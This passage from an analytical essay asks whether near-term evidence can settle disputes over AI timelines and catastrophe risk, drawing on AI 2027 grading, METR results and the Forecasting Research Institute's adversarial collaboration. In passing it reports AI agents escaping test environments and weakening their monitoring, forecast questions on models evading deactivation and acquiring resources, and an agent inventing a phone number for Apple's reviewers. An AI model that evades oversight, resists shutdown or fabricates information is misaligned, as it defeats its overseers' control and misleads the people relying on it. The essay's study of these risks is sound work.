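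A defender of the prediction could point to the word "independently". The mathematician Najib Idrissi, who uses AI models to look for proofs and counterexamples, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that they "still need considerable supervision". When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find errors in it and then reads it critically himself. But this supervision is mostly checking, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Other people also check most human scientists' work, so those scientists wouldn't count as independent either if the word ruled out checking.

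The prediction is easier to defend because it refers to "science." Mathematics requires no laboratory, and there is usually a definite answer to whether a proof is correct. The workshop's skeptics expected AI to struggle where tasks are hard to specify and progress requires trial and error in the physical world. AI's success in mathematics is consistent with that expectation, but it contradicts a general claim that AI could not make discoveries.

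### Whether a shared miss favors either side

Two camps may make the same prediction with different confidence, so its failure can still be evidence for one camp over the other. The *AI 2027* team said they agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029. Their median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035, and they still considered 2027 plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect strong AGI anytime soon. The *AI 2027* team must therefore have thought early scientific discoveries by AI considerably more likely than Narayanan and Kapoor did.

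Suppose such discoveries had a 30 percent chance of happening before 2029 under the fast-progress view and a 5 percent chance under the normal-technology view. People on both sides would predict that they won't happen, but if they did, that would favor the fast-progress view by a factor of six. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would then give the fast-progress view a probability of about 86 percent.

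That ratio is probably too high for mathematics alone. The usual reasons for expecting slow progress apply least to mathematics, so someone who held the normal-technology view might have given AI a 15 percent chance of major discoveries there. The factor would then be two, and the same person would end at 67 percent. The prediction was published without probabilities, so nobody can recover the true ratio, and people can easily choose one that suits their present opinion. Still, it is hard to find plausible probabilities that would make the miss neutral or evidence for slow progress.

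The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls an older agreement of this kind in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He writes that even his most skeptical colleagues would have said twenty years ago that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. He thinks this has now happened, and he objects to people who respond by choosing a new signpost that AI has not yet reached.

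The complaint is fair when people give no reason for the change. But some may have assumed that only a mind capable of nearly everything could solve such problems. If AI can solve them while failing at ordinary office work, that assumption was wrong, and the signpost is weaker evidence than it seemed. Someone who argues this way should be able to name the missing ability and commit to taking the next signpost seriously if AI acquires that ability.

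### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* contained many measurable predictions, which its authors have been grading in public. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that quantitative measures were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65 percent figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, but nearly half of those were about computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want to count so heavily. In July they raised the overall figure to about 75 percent.

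By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. AI's contribution to AI research lagged behind the other measures, partly because they now thought AI had helped less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but they judged that this had not happened.

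Meanwhile their forecasts moved in both directions. Between the publication of *AI 2027* and the joint statement seven months later, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI slipped from 2028 to 2030 and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Then coding agents improved faster than they had expected. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI to program from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

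The largest revision followed METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development. They called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, which is much more demanding than anything in the joint statement.

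Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. A result that surprising might be mistaken. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 4 percent chance that the speed-up was real, and a 10 percent chance that METR would mistakenly report one if it was not. After reading the report, she should raise the 4 percent to only 29 percent. METR also would not have been surprised if the total acceleration were 1.3 times or 3 times. But the report was only the biggest of several reasons for the revision, and several simple extrapolations of other trends also gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028.

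AI progress in 2026 has surprised other forecasters too. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that by early March METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, up from five for the previous model. Cotra thought her forecast already looked much too conservative, although the uncertainty range for the new measurement was about 5 to 66 hours.

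These revisions are good evidence that near-term observations can change people's views on how fast AI will progress, since the *AI 2027* forecasts moved by years. Whether the two camps also converge depends on how Narayanan and Kapoor respond, because a revision by one side alone can widen the gap. They make an exception for AI that improves itself, and in the joint statement in Asterisk they accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

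### What the speed-up means for the slower models

Someone who accepts Amdahl's law can also accept METR's estimate. Under that law, a speed-up of 1.7 times requires AI to do at least 41 percent of the work, so the estimate rules out any lower ceiling on AI's share. It is still compatible with a ceiling of 50 percent, which would limit research to twice its old pace.

It should still raise the ceiling that such a person expects. Suppose she began by thinking that the share of the work AI could ever do was equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 percent. Her median would be 50 percent, for a maximum speed-up of two times. Once she learns that the share is at least 41 percent, her median rises to about 71 percent and the maximum to 3.4 times. On these assumptions, her median ceiling is always twice the speed-up she has already seen, so she could raise her forecast every year without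 ever expecting an explosion.

The estimate fits the other slower models even more easily. The fizzle model allows rapid gains before the plateau, and the expanding pie model allows very fast progress as long as people remain necessary. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against a plateau very soon, but it tells us little about whether one will come in 2028.

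### Indicators that could separate the views

Toner and colleagues still think better data would be worth having. Some of their proposed indicators track abilities that AI would need for almost any research, such as completing projects that take people months, handling messy tasks with unclear goals, and learning new skills on the job. METR was already measuring the length of tasks AI could complete, but few good measures of the other abilities existed.

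They also sort AI research tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels and warned that evidence about those might not appear until shortly before full automation. Until then, they suggest watching how quickly AI advances through the lower two. In August the AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, mentioned preliminary results that bear on the higher levels. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing. But the tasks had verifiable answers, so a skeptic can again object that AI has mastered only the part that is easy to specify.

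Evidence from inside AI companies would better distinguish fast forecasts from slow ones, if companies disclosed it. For instance, if the expanding pie model is right, researchers should keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over their old work. Employment figures might show too late that this isn't happening, because a company could keep employing researchers well after it stopped relying on them.

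Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Several are about oversight, such as how often AI systems try to subvert research and what they may do without human approval. The most useful metric for telling the forecasts apart is probably a comparison of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If an explosion is coming, AI alone should catch up with the mixed teams on every kind of task, whereas if Amdahl's law holds, people should keep contributing to certain tasks however much AI improves elsewhere. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and the choice of tasks can decide the result. Companies could much more easily report the share of their research budget spent on computing, but that share could rise under all four models.

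Surveys are easy to run but hard to trust. The AI Futures Project cites an Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two. These estimates differ so much that forecasters who expect fast progress and those who expect slow progress can each find one that fits their view.

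The two sides ended their joint statement by saying that they were working together on metrics to distinguish in advance between the futures they expect. They do not appear to have published any. The closest project is CRUX, which Kapoor, Narayanan and more than a dozen others launched in April 2026. Its members have a range of expectations about AI and include Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped organize the CSET workshop, but none of the *AI 2027* authors.

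CRUX gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and closely studies how they carry them out. This could weaken both of the excuses that the workshop identified. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate AI's abilities, because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. Benchmarks can also understate those abilities, because an agent may fail for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA. CRUX tasks are hard to specify precisely, and a person can step in to remove incidental obstacles.

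In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, most of which was spent on monitoring the app's status. The agent forgot where it had stored some credentials and made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A person had to intervene because of one of these errors. Both camps could have predicted this result, since they agree that AI can do impressive things and still fail at simple ones. The team also plans to test the automation of AI research, where the camps' predictions differ more. But a single trial can show only that AI can do something, and much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI will remain unreliable at things it can sometimes do.

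## Studies that measured how much signposts would change minds

Another way to test the argument is to ask people on both sides what evidence would change their minds. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of AI catastrophe. They spent two months looking for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. They forecast that the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

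### A tournament and a collaboration

The project followed a tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the near term but disagreed about extinction.

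One possible reason, which Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, is that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments for AI risk before. The 2023 project gave people much more time with them. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10 percent. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls. By the end, each group could summarize the other's best arguments in much the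 same way the other group did.

Their estimates barely converged. The skeptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. In the earlier calculations, Bob started from the skeptics' median and Ann from the concerned group's. The event they estimated was somewhat narrower than AI catastrophe as defined at the start. It included only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent AI-run dictatorship over a large population would not count.

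Such limited movement may be normal for this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in general, and only about 34 percent reported that anyone's beliefs had changed.

One skeptic thought there was about a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would prompt them to revise their estimate, almost certainly upward. "Then the obvious occurred to me," the skeptic wrote, "maybe that means my forecast is too low." This reasoning follows directly from Bayes' rule. The skeptic multiplied the estimate by ten, though it was still tiny.

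### How the institute measured a question's worth

Rosenberg and colleagues measure the value of information, the expected change in one person's belief from knowing an answer, by the expected improvement in the person's log score. This score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let p be the person's present risk estimate, and c the probability they give to the answer being yes. Let q₁ be their estimate if the answer is yes and q₀ their estimate if it is no. Then

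value of information = c × K(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × K(q₀, p),

where K(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. The institute chose a logarithmic measure because it thinks a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

For example, suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Their risk estimate would rise to 28 percent if AI showed this and fall to 15.7 percent if it did not. The value of information for this question, using base-10 logarithms, is 0.0045. This is about 2 percent of the maximum for the same person, 0.217, which a question would score if its answer revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. The concerned group's best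 questions had comparable scores.

For the value of discrimination, which compares two people, the institute measures the disagreement between estimates a and b as K(a, b) + K(b, a). If D is the disagreement now, D₁ the disagreement after a yes and D₀ the disagreement after a no, then

value of discrimination = D − [c × D₁ + (1 − c) × D₀].

The two people usually give different probabilities of a yes, so the institute takes the geometric mean of their odds. A positive value means the answer should bring the two closer together, and a negative value means it should move them further apart.

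### The best question the groups could share

The question that did the most to bring the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Each side had 11 people, which made 121 possible pairs of opponents, and this question was the most useful one for 49 of those pairs.

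The median pair on this question were a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Their combined probability of a yes is about 22 percent. By the formula, the answer should remove 5.35 percent of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as the gap narrowing by about 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.48, apparently because they applied the percentage from the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, a similarly small narrowing of one point.

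Even that small effect depends on whose probability one uses. Yael's forecast implies that the gap will stay at 22.7 points on average, because Yael cannot expect to become less worried and Blake would barely move. Blake, who thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, expects Yael's estimate to fall and the gap to narrow by about 1.8 points. The predicted convergence therefore comes mostly from Blake's expectation that Yael will turn out to have been too worried.

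The same is true of the groups as a whole. The median skeptic gave a yes only a 1 percent chance, so most of the expected convergence comes from a no, after which the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25 to about 23 percent. After a yes, the skeptics' median would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. The gap would still be about 24 points, but the concerned group's odds would be about 33 times the skeptics' instead of 333 times. That could matter for decisions even if the groups still seemed far apart, since one skeptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

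These results support the conclusion that near-term evidence will not settle the dispute, but not every premise behind it. On several questions, the groups made very different predictions about the years before 2030. The median chance of a yes on the METR question was 25 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the skeptics. On whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing convergent subgoals, such as self-preservation, the medians were 65 and 14 percent. Yet the answer to that second question would not have changed the median person's risk estimate in either group. People can therefore disagree about the near term without treating the outcome as a test of their long-term views.

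An undecided observer might reasonably learn more than either group. Suppose she thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right about AI, and uses each group's median forecasts for the METR question. Her risk estimate would start at about 12 percent. The concerned group considered a yes 25 times as likely as the other group did, so a yes would raise her estimate to about 24 percent, while a no would lower it to about 10 percent. Her estimate would change much more than the typical participant's because she would be learning which group to trust as well as what AI can do. But this assumes that whichever group is right about AI in 2030 is also more likely to be right about AI in 2100.

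### Why the groups had different best questions

The groups' top five questions did not overlap, except for questions about whether their own peers would change their minds. The percentages below are shares of the maximum possible value of information for the median member of each group.

| Concerned group | Value | Skeptics | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 1.15% |
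| Major powers are at declared war for a year | 2.04% | Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.45% |
| METR finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 1.35% | AI autonomously sways a democratic election | 0.03% |
| METR finds these abilities (shorter version) | 1.74% | A developer shuts down an AI for seeking power | 0.04% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 1.51% | The US and China join a body on AI safety standards | 0.03% |

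The differences follow from each group's reasons for its estimate. Many skeptics thought killing every human would be extremely difficult, so they wanted to know whether a weapon capable of it was likely to exist. They also doubted that AI would seek power by default, and real examples of power-seeking would weaken that doubt. The concerned group already expected AI to become capable enough, and was most uncertain about whether anyone could align it. Both groups gave a 5 percent chance to an agreed solution to alignment in principle, which would have cut the concerned group's median estimate to 2 percent and left the skeptics' at 0.10 percent.

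The groups also distrusted each other's authorities. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's would not change. Learning whether this had happened would increase disagreement by about 10 percent for the median pair. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that something convincing had happened, so they were probably not planning to copy their peers.

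Economic growth was a surprisingly weak crux. The median person in each group would not have changed their risk estimate on learning that the US economy had grown by at least 4 percent a year on average from 2023 to 2030. One participant pointed out that it grew that fast in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear connection between growth and the risk. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, at about 9 percent of the maximum. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would have raised their risk estimates, eight would have lowered them and four would not have changed them. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that very dangerous AI was close.

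Most milestones in AI's abilities were weak signposts for a similar reason. The concerned group gave a 65 percent chance that AI would be able to write long, bug-free programs before 2030, and the skeptics gave 70 percent. Because both groups already expected this, seeing it happen would change neither group's mind much. Good programming ability is also weak evidence about whether AI will turn on people or whether people could stop it.

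The exact ranking of the questions is not very reliable, because each group had only 11 people. The institute tested the ranking by repeatedly drawing new groups at random from the same participants. A few of the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but most of the skeptics' ranking was noise. The finding that the two groups cared about different things is more reliable than the order of any two neighboring questions.

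### Where the groups part

The groups disagreed much less about whether powerful AI will arrive than about what will happen afterward. Both thought that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. But when asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

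Skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Even if AI could do 95 percent of cognitive work, important tasks might still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software, and AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Companies or governments might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. The median skeptic put the chance of this at about 20 percent, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group.

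The groups came closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included AI causing extinction, the loss of half the human population, or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median for at least one of them was 40 percent and the skeptics' 30, but they expected these outcomes at very different times:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
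| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The medians for the separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole, because they can come from different people.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe. It is, but the two groups still disagree widely despite their similar totals. The median estimate of the chance that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12 percent in the concerned group and about 0.02 percent among the skeptics. The wider set of outcomes also includes ones that people could cause by misusing AI, such as a worldwide surveillance state. Nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 3023, and most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

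The dates still help show where the two groups disagree. The skeptics, unlike the concerned group, allow for centuries between AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work and AI that runs the world. The groups therefore disagree mainly about systems well beyond any that existed in 2023, as the argument about the danger threshold would suggest. This disagreement also affects how reasonable it seems to wait. Someone who expects humans to remain in charge until 2450 can plan to respond to warning signs over many generations, while someone whose date is 2045 may get only a few years of them.

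### The questions in December 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, but AI has already settled at least one, which was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis qualifies because that problem is on both lists, though a panel still has to formally decide whether prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the proof.

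The skeptics had put the chance of AI solving such a problem at 20 percent, and the concerned group had put it at 10 percent. The question was also a very poor crux. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20 percent if AI solved such a problem and about 24 percent if it did not. The skeptics' median was 0.12 percent if it did and 0.10 percent if it did not. By the participants' own forecasts, one of the most famous achievements in the history of AI should have changed few minds and left the typical concerned participant slightly less worried.

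Participants spent no more than ten minutes on that forecast, and they had to average over every way AI might solve such a problem. In 2023 some may have pictured a specialized program that could do nothing else. The proof came from a general model, in a year when similar models also sped up AI research and broke into other companies' computers. Someone who now knows this could reasonably update more than the participants predicted.

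The METR question still appears to be open, though events have come closer to a yes than most skeptics expected. Some of OpenAI's agents have escaped a test environment, and others have weakened their monitoring. But a yes requires an outside evaluator to conclude that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all in realistic conditions, and an escape shows only part of this. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low, but that does not imply a no, because a model could have all three abilities and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

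The wording also leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment. One evaluator might count a model as evading deactivation if it started a spare copy of itself on a rented computer, while another might require that it could survive a determined search by its developer, which would be far harder. If their different standards led to different answers, a panel would have to decide.

The answer to another question may already be yes on a generous reading. The question was whether developers would try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it sought power, and qualifying behavior includes hacking and circumventing a developer's restrictions. OpenAI's pause in access to its model for very long tasks might count, though it is debatable whether a temporary pause amounts to disabling a model. The concerned group had put the chance of a yes at 30 percent and the skeptics at 5 percent. A yes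 would have put the concerned group's median risk estimate at 30 percent and the skeptics' at 0.20 percent.

That case illustrates a problem the institute had foreseen. When asked to imagine a shutdown, a concerned participant might picture an AI fighting its developers, while a skeptic might picture a routine repair. They would seem to disagree about what the same event means, when they were imagining different events. Once they can see what happened, they may agree more than their forecasts implied.

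Early this year, it was still an open question whether an AI would be more accurate in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters. In February the institute was asking people when AI would overtake superforecasters on its benchmark, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI.

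### Predicted and actual changes of mind

The study's main result depends on people knowing how they would react to events, and some evidence suggests they don't. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the project, and three of those six gave the public and political reaction to GPT-4 as a reason. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because public awareness had made coordination to slow AI research seem more likely. Yet the same group had predicted only a small change if the US government adopted a package of AI policies, with a median estimate of 20 percent if it did and 23 percent if it did not.

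The concerned group's median fell by five points in two months, about four times the narrowing that the best question was expected to produce by 2030. Some of that fall had other causes, including the discussions. But it suggests that people may underestimate how much events will change their minds, perhaps because it is hard to imagine an event as vividly as they will experience it.

The study also shows that the argument doesn't cover some near-term evidence. Its premises concern what people can learn from AI systems below the danger threshold. But the risk also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond to AI, which people can observe now. Both skeptics and concerned participants thought this response would matter.

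Forecasts of this kind also changed with the time people spent on them. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. Assuming the answer was yes, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 37 percent when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent about an hour. With more time, the group went from treating the disasters as a reason to raise its estimate to treating them as a reason to lower it. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

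The surest way to measure how much people have changed their minds is to ask them again. The institute now does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In June 2026 it repeated a question for the first time, about AI's effect on society by 2040, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In a later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population. If the institute repeats that question, it can compare actual changes in risk estimates with the small changes people predicted in 2023. The *AI 2027* group's published revisions do not allow this comparison, because they are mainly about how soon AI will gain certain abilities.

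### Whether accuracy so far favors either side

If people who forecast the near term well also tended to agree about the long term, an undecided observer could follow them. The institute looked for such a pattern in 2025, when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. It reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

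Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The figures are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

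Each of the four results favored the experts by a factor of two to four. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single result. If they had been independent, they would have favored the experts by a combined factor of about 65.

The experts, who gave the higher risk estimates, predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters. But this compares only two groups, and the experts may simply have been optimistic about technology in general. They also predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Both groups were too optimistic about those two technologies, and the experts' forecasts were less accurate.

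The institute found correlations close to zero between individuals' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Those correlations used all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so they do not show whether the people who were most accurate about AI were more or less worried. Even if those people were more worried, they could be right about how fast AI advances and still be wrong about what it will do once it is past the danger threshold.

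These results weaken an argument that one reader made below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration. The reader called it an "extremely strong signal" that a long, complicated case for AI risk is not good enough when it fails to move people with excellent predictive records. Those records are mostly on short-term political questions, and on AI the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to something that happened within three years. The reader may still be right to distrust long arguments about the future, since the experts' better forecasts of test scores do not show that their reasoning about extinction is sound.

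### Several questions together

The collaboration asked about one event at a time, so nobody can simply add up the results. If twenty questions each closed 5 percent of a gap but most of them measured the same thing, together they would not close all of it. For example, an AI that can evade shutdown is more likely to be able to write and release new AI software without permission. But several surprises in different areas might change someone's mind much more than any one of them would.

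Suppose someone's risk estimate is 10 percent, and each of two warning signs would multiply her odds by four. If the signs are independent, seeing both would raise her estimate to 64 percent. If the second nearly always follows the first, seeing both would raise it to only about 31 percent. Asking about each sign separately doesn't show how much they overlap. The institute's conditional-trees project therefore uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities. Each branch assumes the earlier events on it have happened, so people can say how much a second event would add to the first. The collaboration's organizers also considered questions that experts had proposed for that project.

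Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to find stronger questions than they did, and invited readers to suggest some. But they doubt that people who disagree this much could share a decisive question, because if one existed, those people would already disagree less. They published a later version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

That is a good rule of thumb, but two people can share a decisive question if they disagree enough about its answer. Suppose a yes would put both groups' risk estimates at 90 percent and a no would put both at 0.1 percent. To arrive at their final medians of 20 and 0.12 percent, the concerned group would have to give a yes a 22 percent chance and the skeptics about 0.02 percent, which differ by a factor of 1,000. The largest such difference between the groups' medians on any question was a factor of 45, on the two escalating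 disasters, to which the concerned group gave a 9 percent chance and the skeptics 0.2 percent. Even there, a yes would have left their median risk estimates about 37 percentage points apart.

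## Whether a theory without early predictions deserves belief

If near-term evidence cannot settle the dispute, then alignment pessimists hold a theory that has not yet been tested. Critics see this as a reason to reject it. They argue that someone who understands intelligence well enough to be nearly certain of catastrophe should also be able to make some unusual predictions about the years before it. If the theory makes none, they say, its supporters' confidence is unjustified.

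### The demand for predictions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it was prioritizing policy and communications over technical alignment research. It aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Matthew Barnett objected that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent without a global pause, yet rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before then. His own figure was below 20 percent. He thought any model of the world good enough to support such sweeping claims should almost certainly produce predictions others could check.

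A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In their 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent systems, though they do not ask the pessimists to produce an existing hostile superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers could make them friendly, and afterward said that their theory had been compatible with both, a method that Barnett and colleagues compare to theology.

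The same essay says that the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and has done badly. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, denies that it does, arguing that no known model would gain anything by destroying people, because none could take over or survive without them. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the pessimists are reinterpreting their theory to protect it. That would be a good reason to distrust their account of what the theory implies, but it would not show that the theory is false.

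A participant in the discussion of MIRI's strategy pointed out that Bayes' rule makes it hard to claim that the theory is completely untestable. Anyone who became more worried because language models succeeded must think that their failure would have been reassuring, and so cannot also say that the theory implied nothing about language models.

### Predicting the end without the steps

Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts usually get worse as they reach further ahead. Others defended Yudkowsky's claim with examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but it will almost certainly beat any human.

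In these examples, people are confident about the outcome because of what they have already observed. Physicists have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms, and chess programs have beaten many people. Another participant noted that a climate forecast for 2100 implies forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky before then. Barnett also thought the chess analogy assumed too much, including that AI and humanity would be opponents in a game only one of them could win.

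A person can be nearly certain that a lottery ticket will lose without predicting any of the winning numbers, because nearly every possible draw makes it lose. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think that most of the aims an AI might acquire would be disastrous, and that they can therefore be confident of disaster without knowing which aims it will have. But the lottery prediction is justified because every combination is about equally likely, which people can check against past draws. Nobody has shown that training makes an AI's possible aims about equally likely.

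Yudkowsky has also explained why there might be few early signs. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he said that having 95 percent of the technology needed to build a self-replicating organism would not produce even 10 percent of the impact of having all of it. AI may be similar, in which case the lack of early evidence does not count against the pessimists' theory, but they still need other grounds for their confidence.

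### Falsifiability depends on the rival theory

Kokotajlo answered a similar criticism on the web forum LessWrong by arguing that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. In his example, a dog sits in a burning room. People who expect the fire to kill the dog predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. That prediction distinguishes them from people who expect the fire to go out, but not from people who expect it to grow and somehow spare the dog.

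Kokotajlo argues that the pessimists likewise made many predictions that set them apart from people who thought human-level AI was impossible in their lifetimes, or who expected AI to be more like a tool than an agent. But they made none that set them apart from optimists who also expected powerful AI agents. Those optimists made no distinctive predictions either, so the pessimists could equally call the optimists' view unfalsifiable.

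Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data, when more than one theory fits everything observed so far. It is common in science and often temporary. In the 1580s, Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. His system could give the same planetary positions as Copernicus's, in which the Earth moves. Direct evidence of the Earth's motion came only in the 1720s, when James Bradley detected its effect on the apparent positions of stars. By then most astronomers had already accepted that the Earth moves, largely because this fitted Newton's physics.

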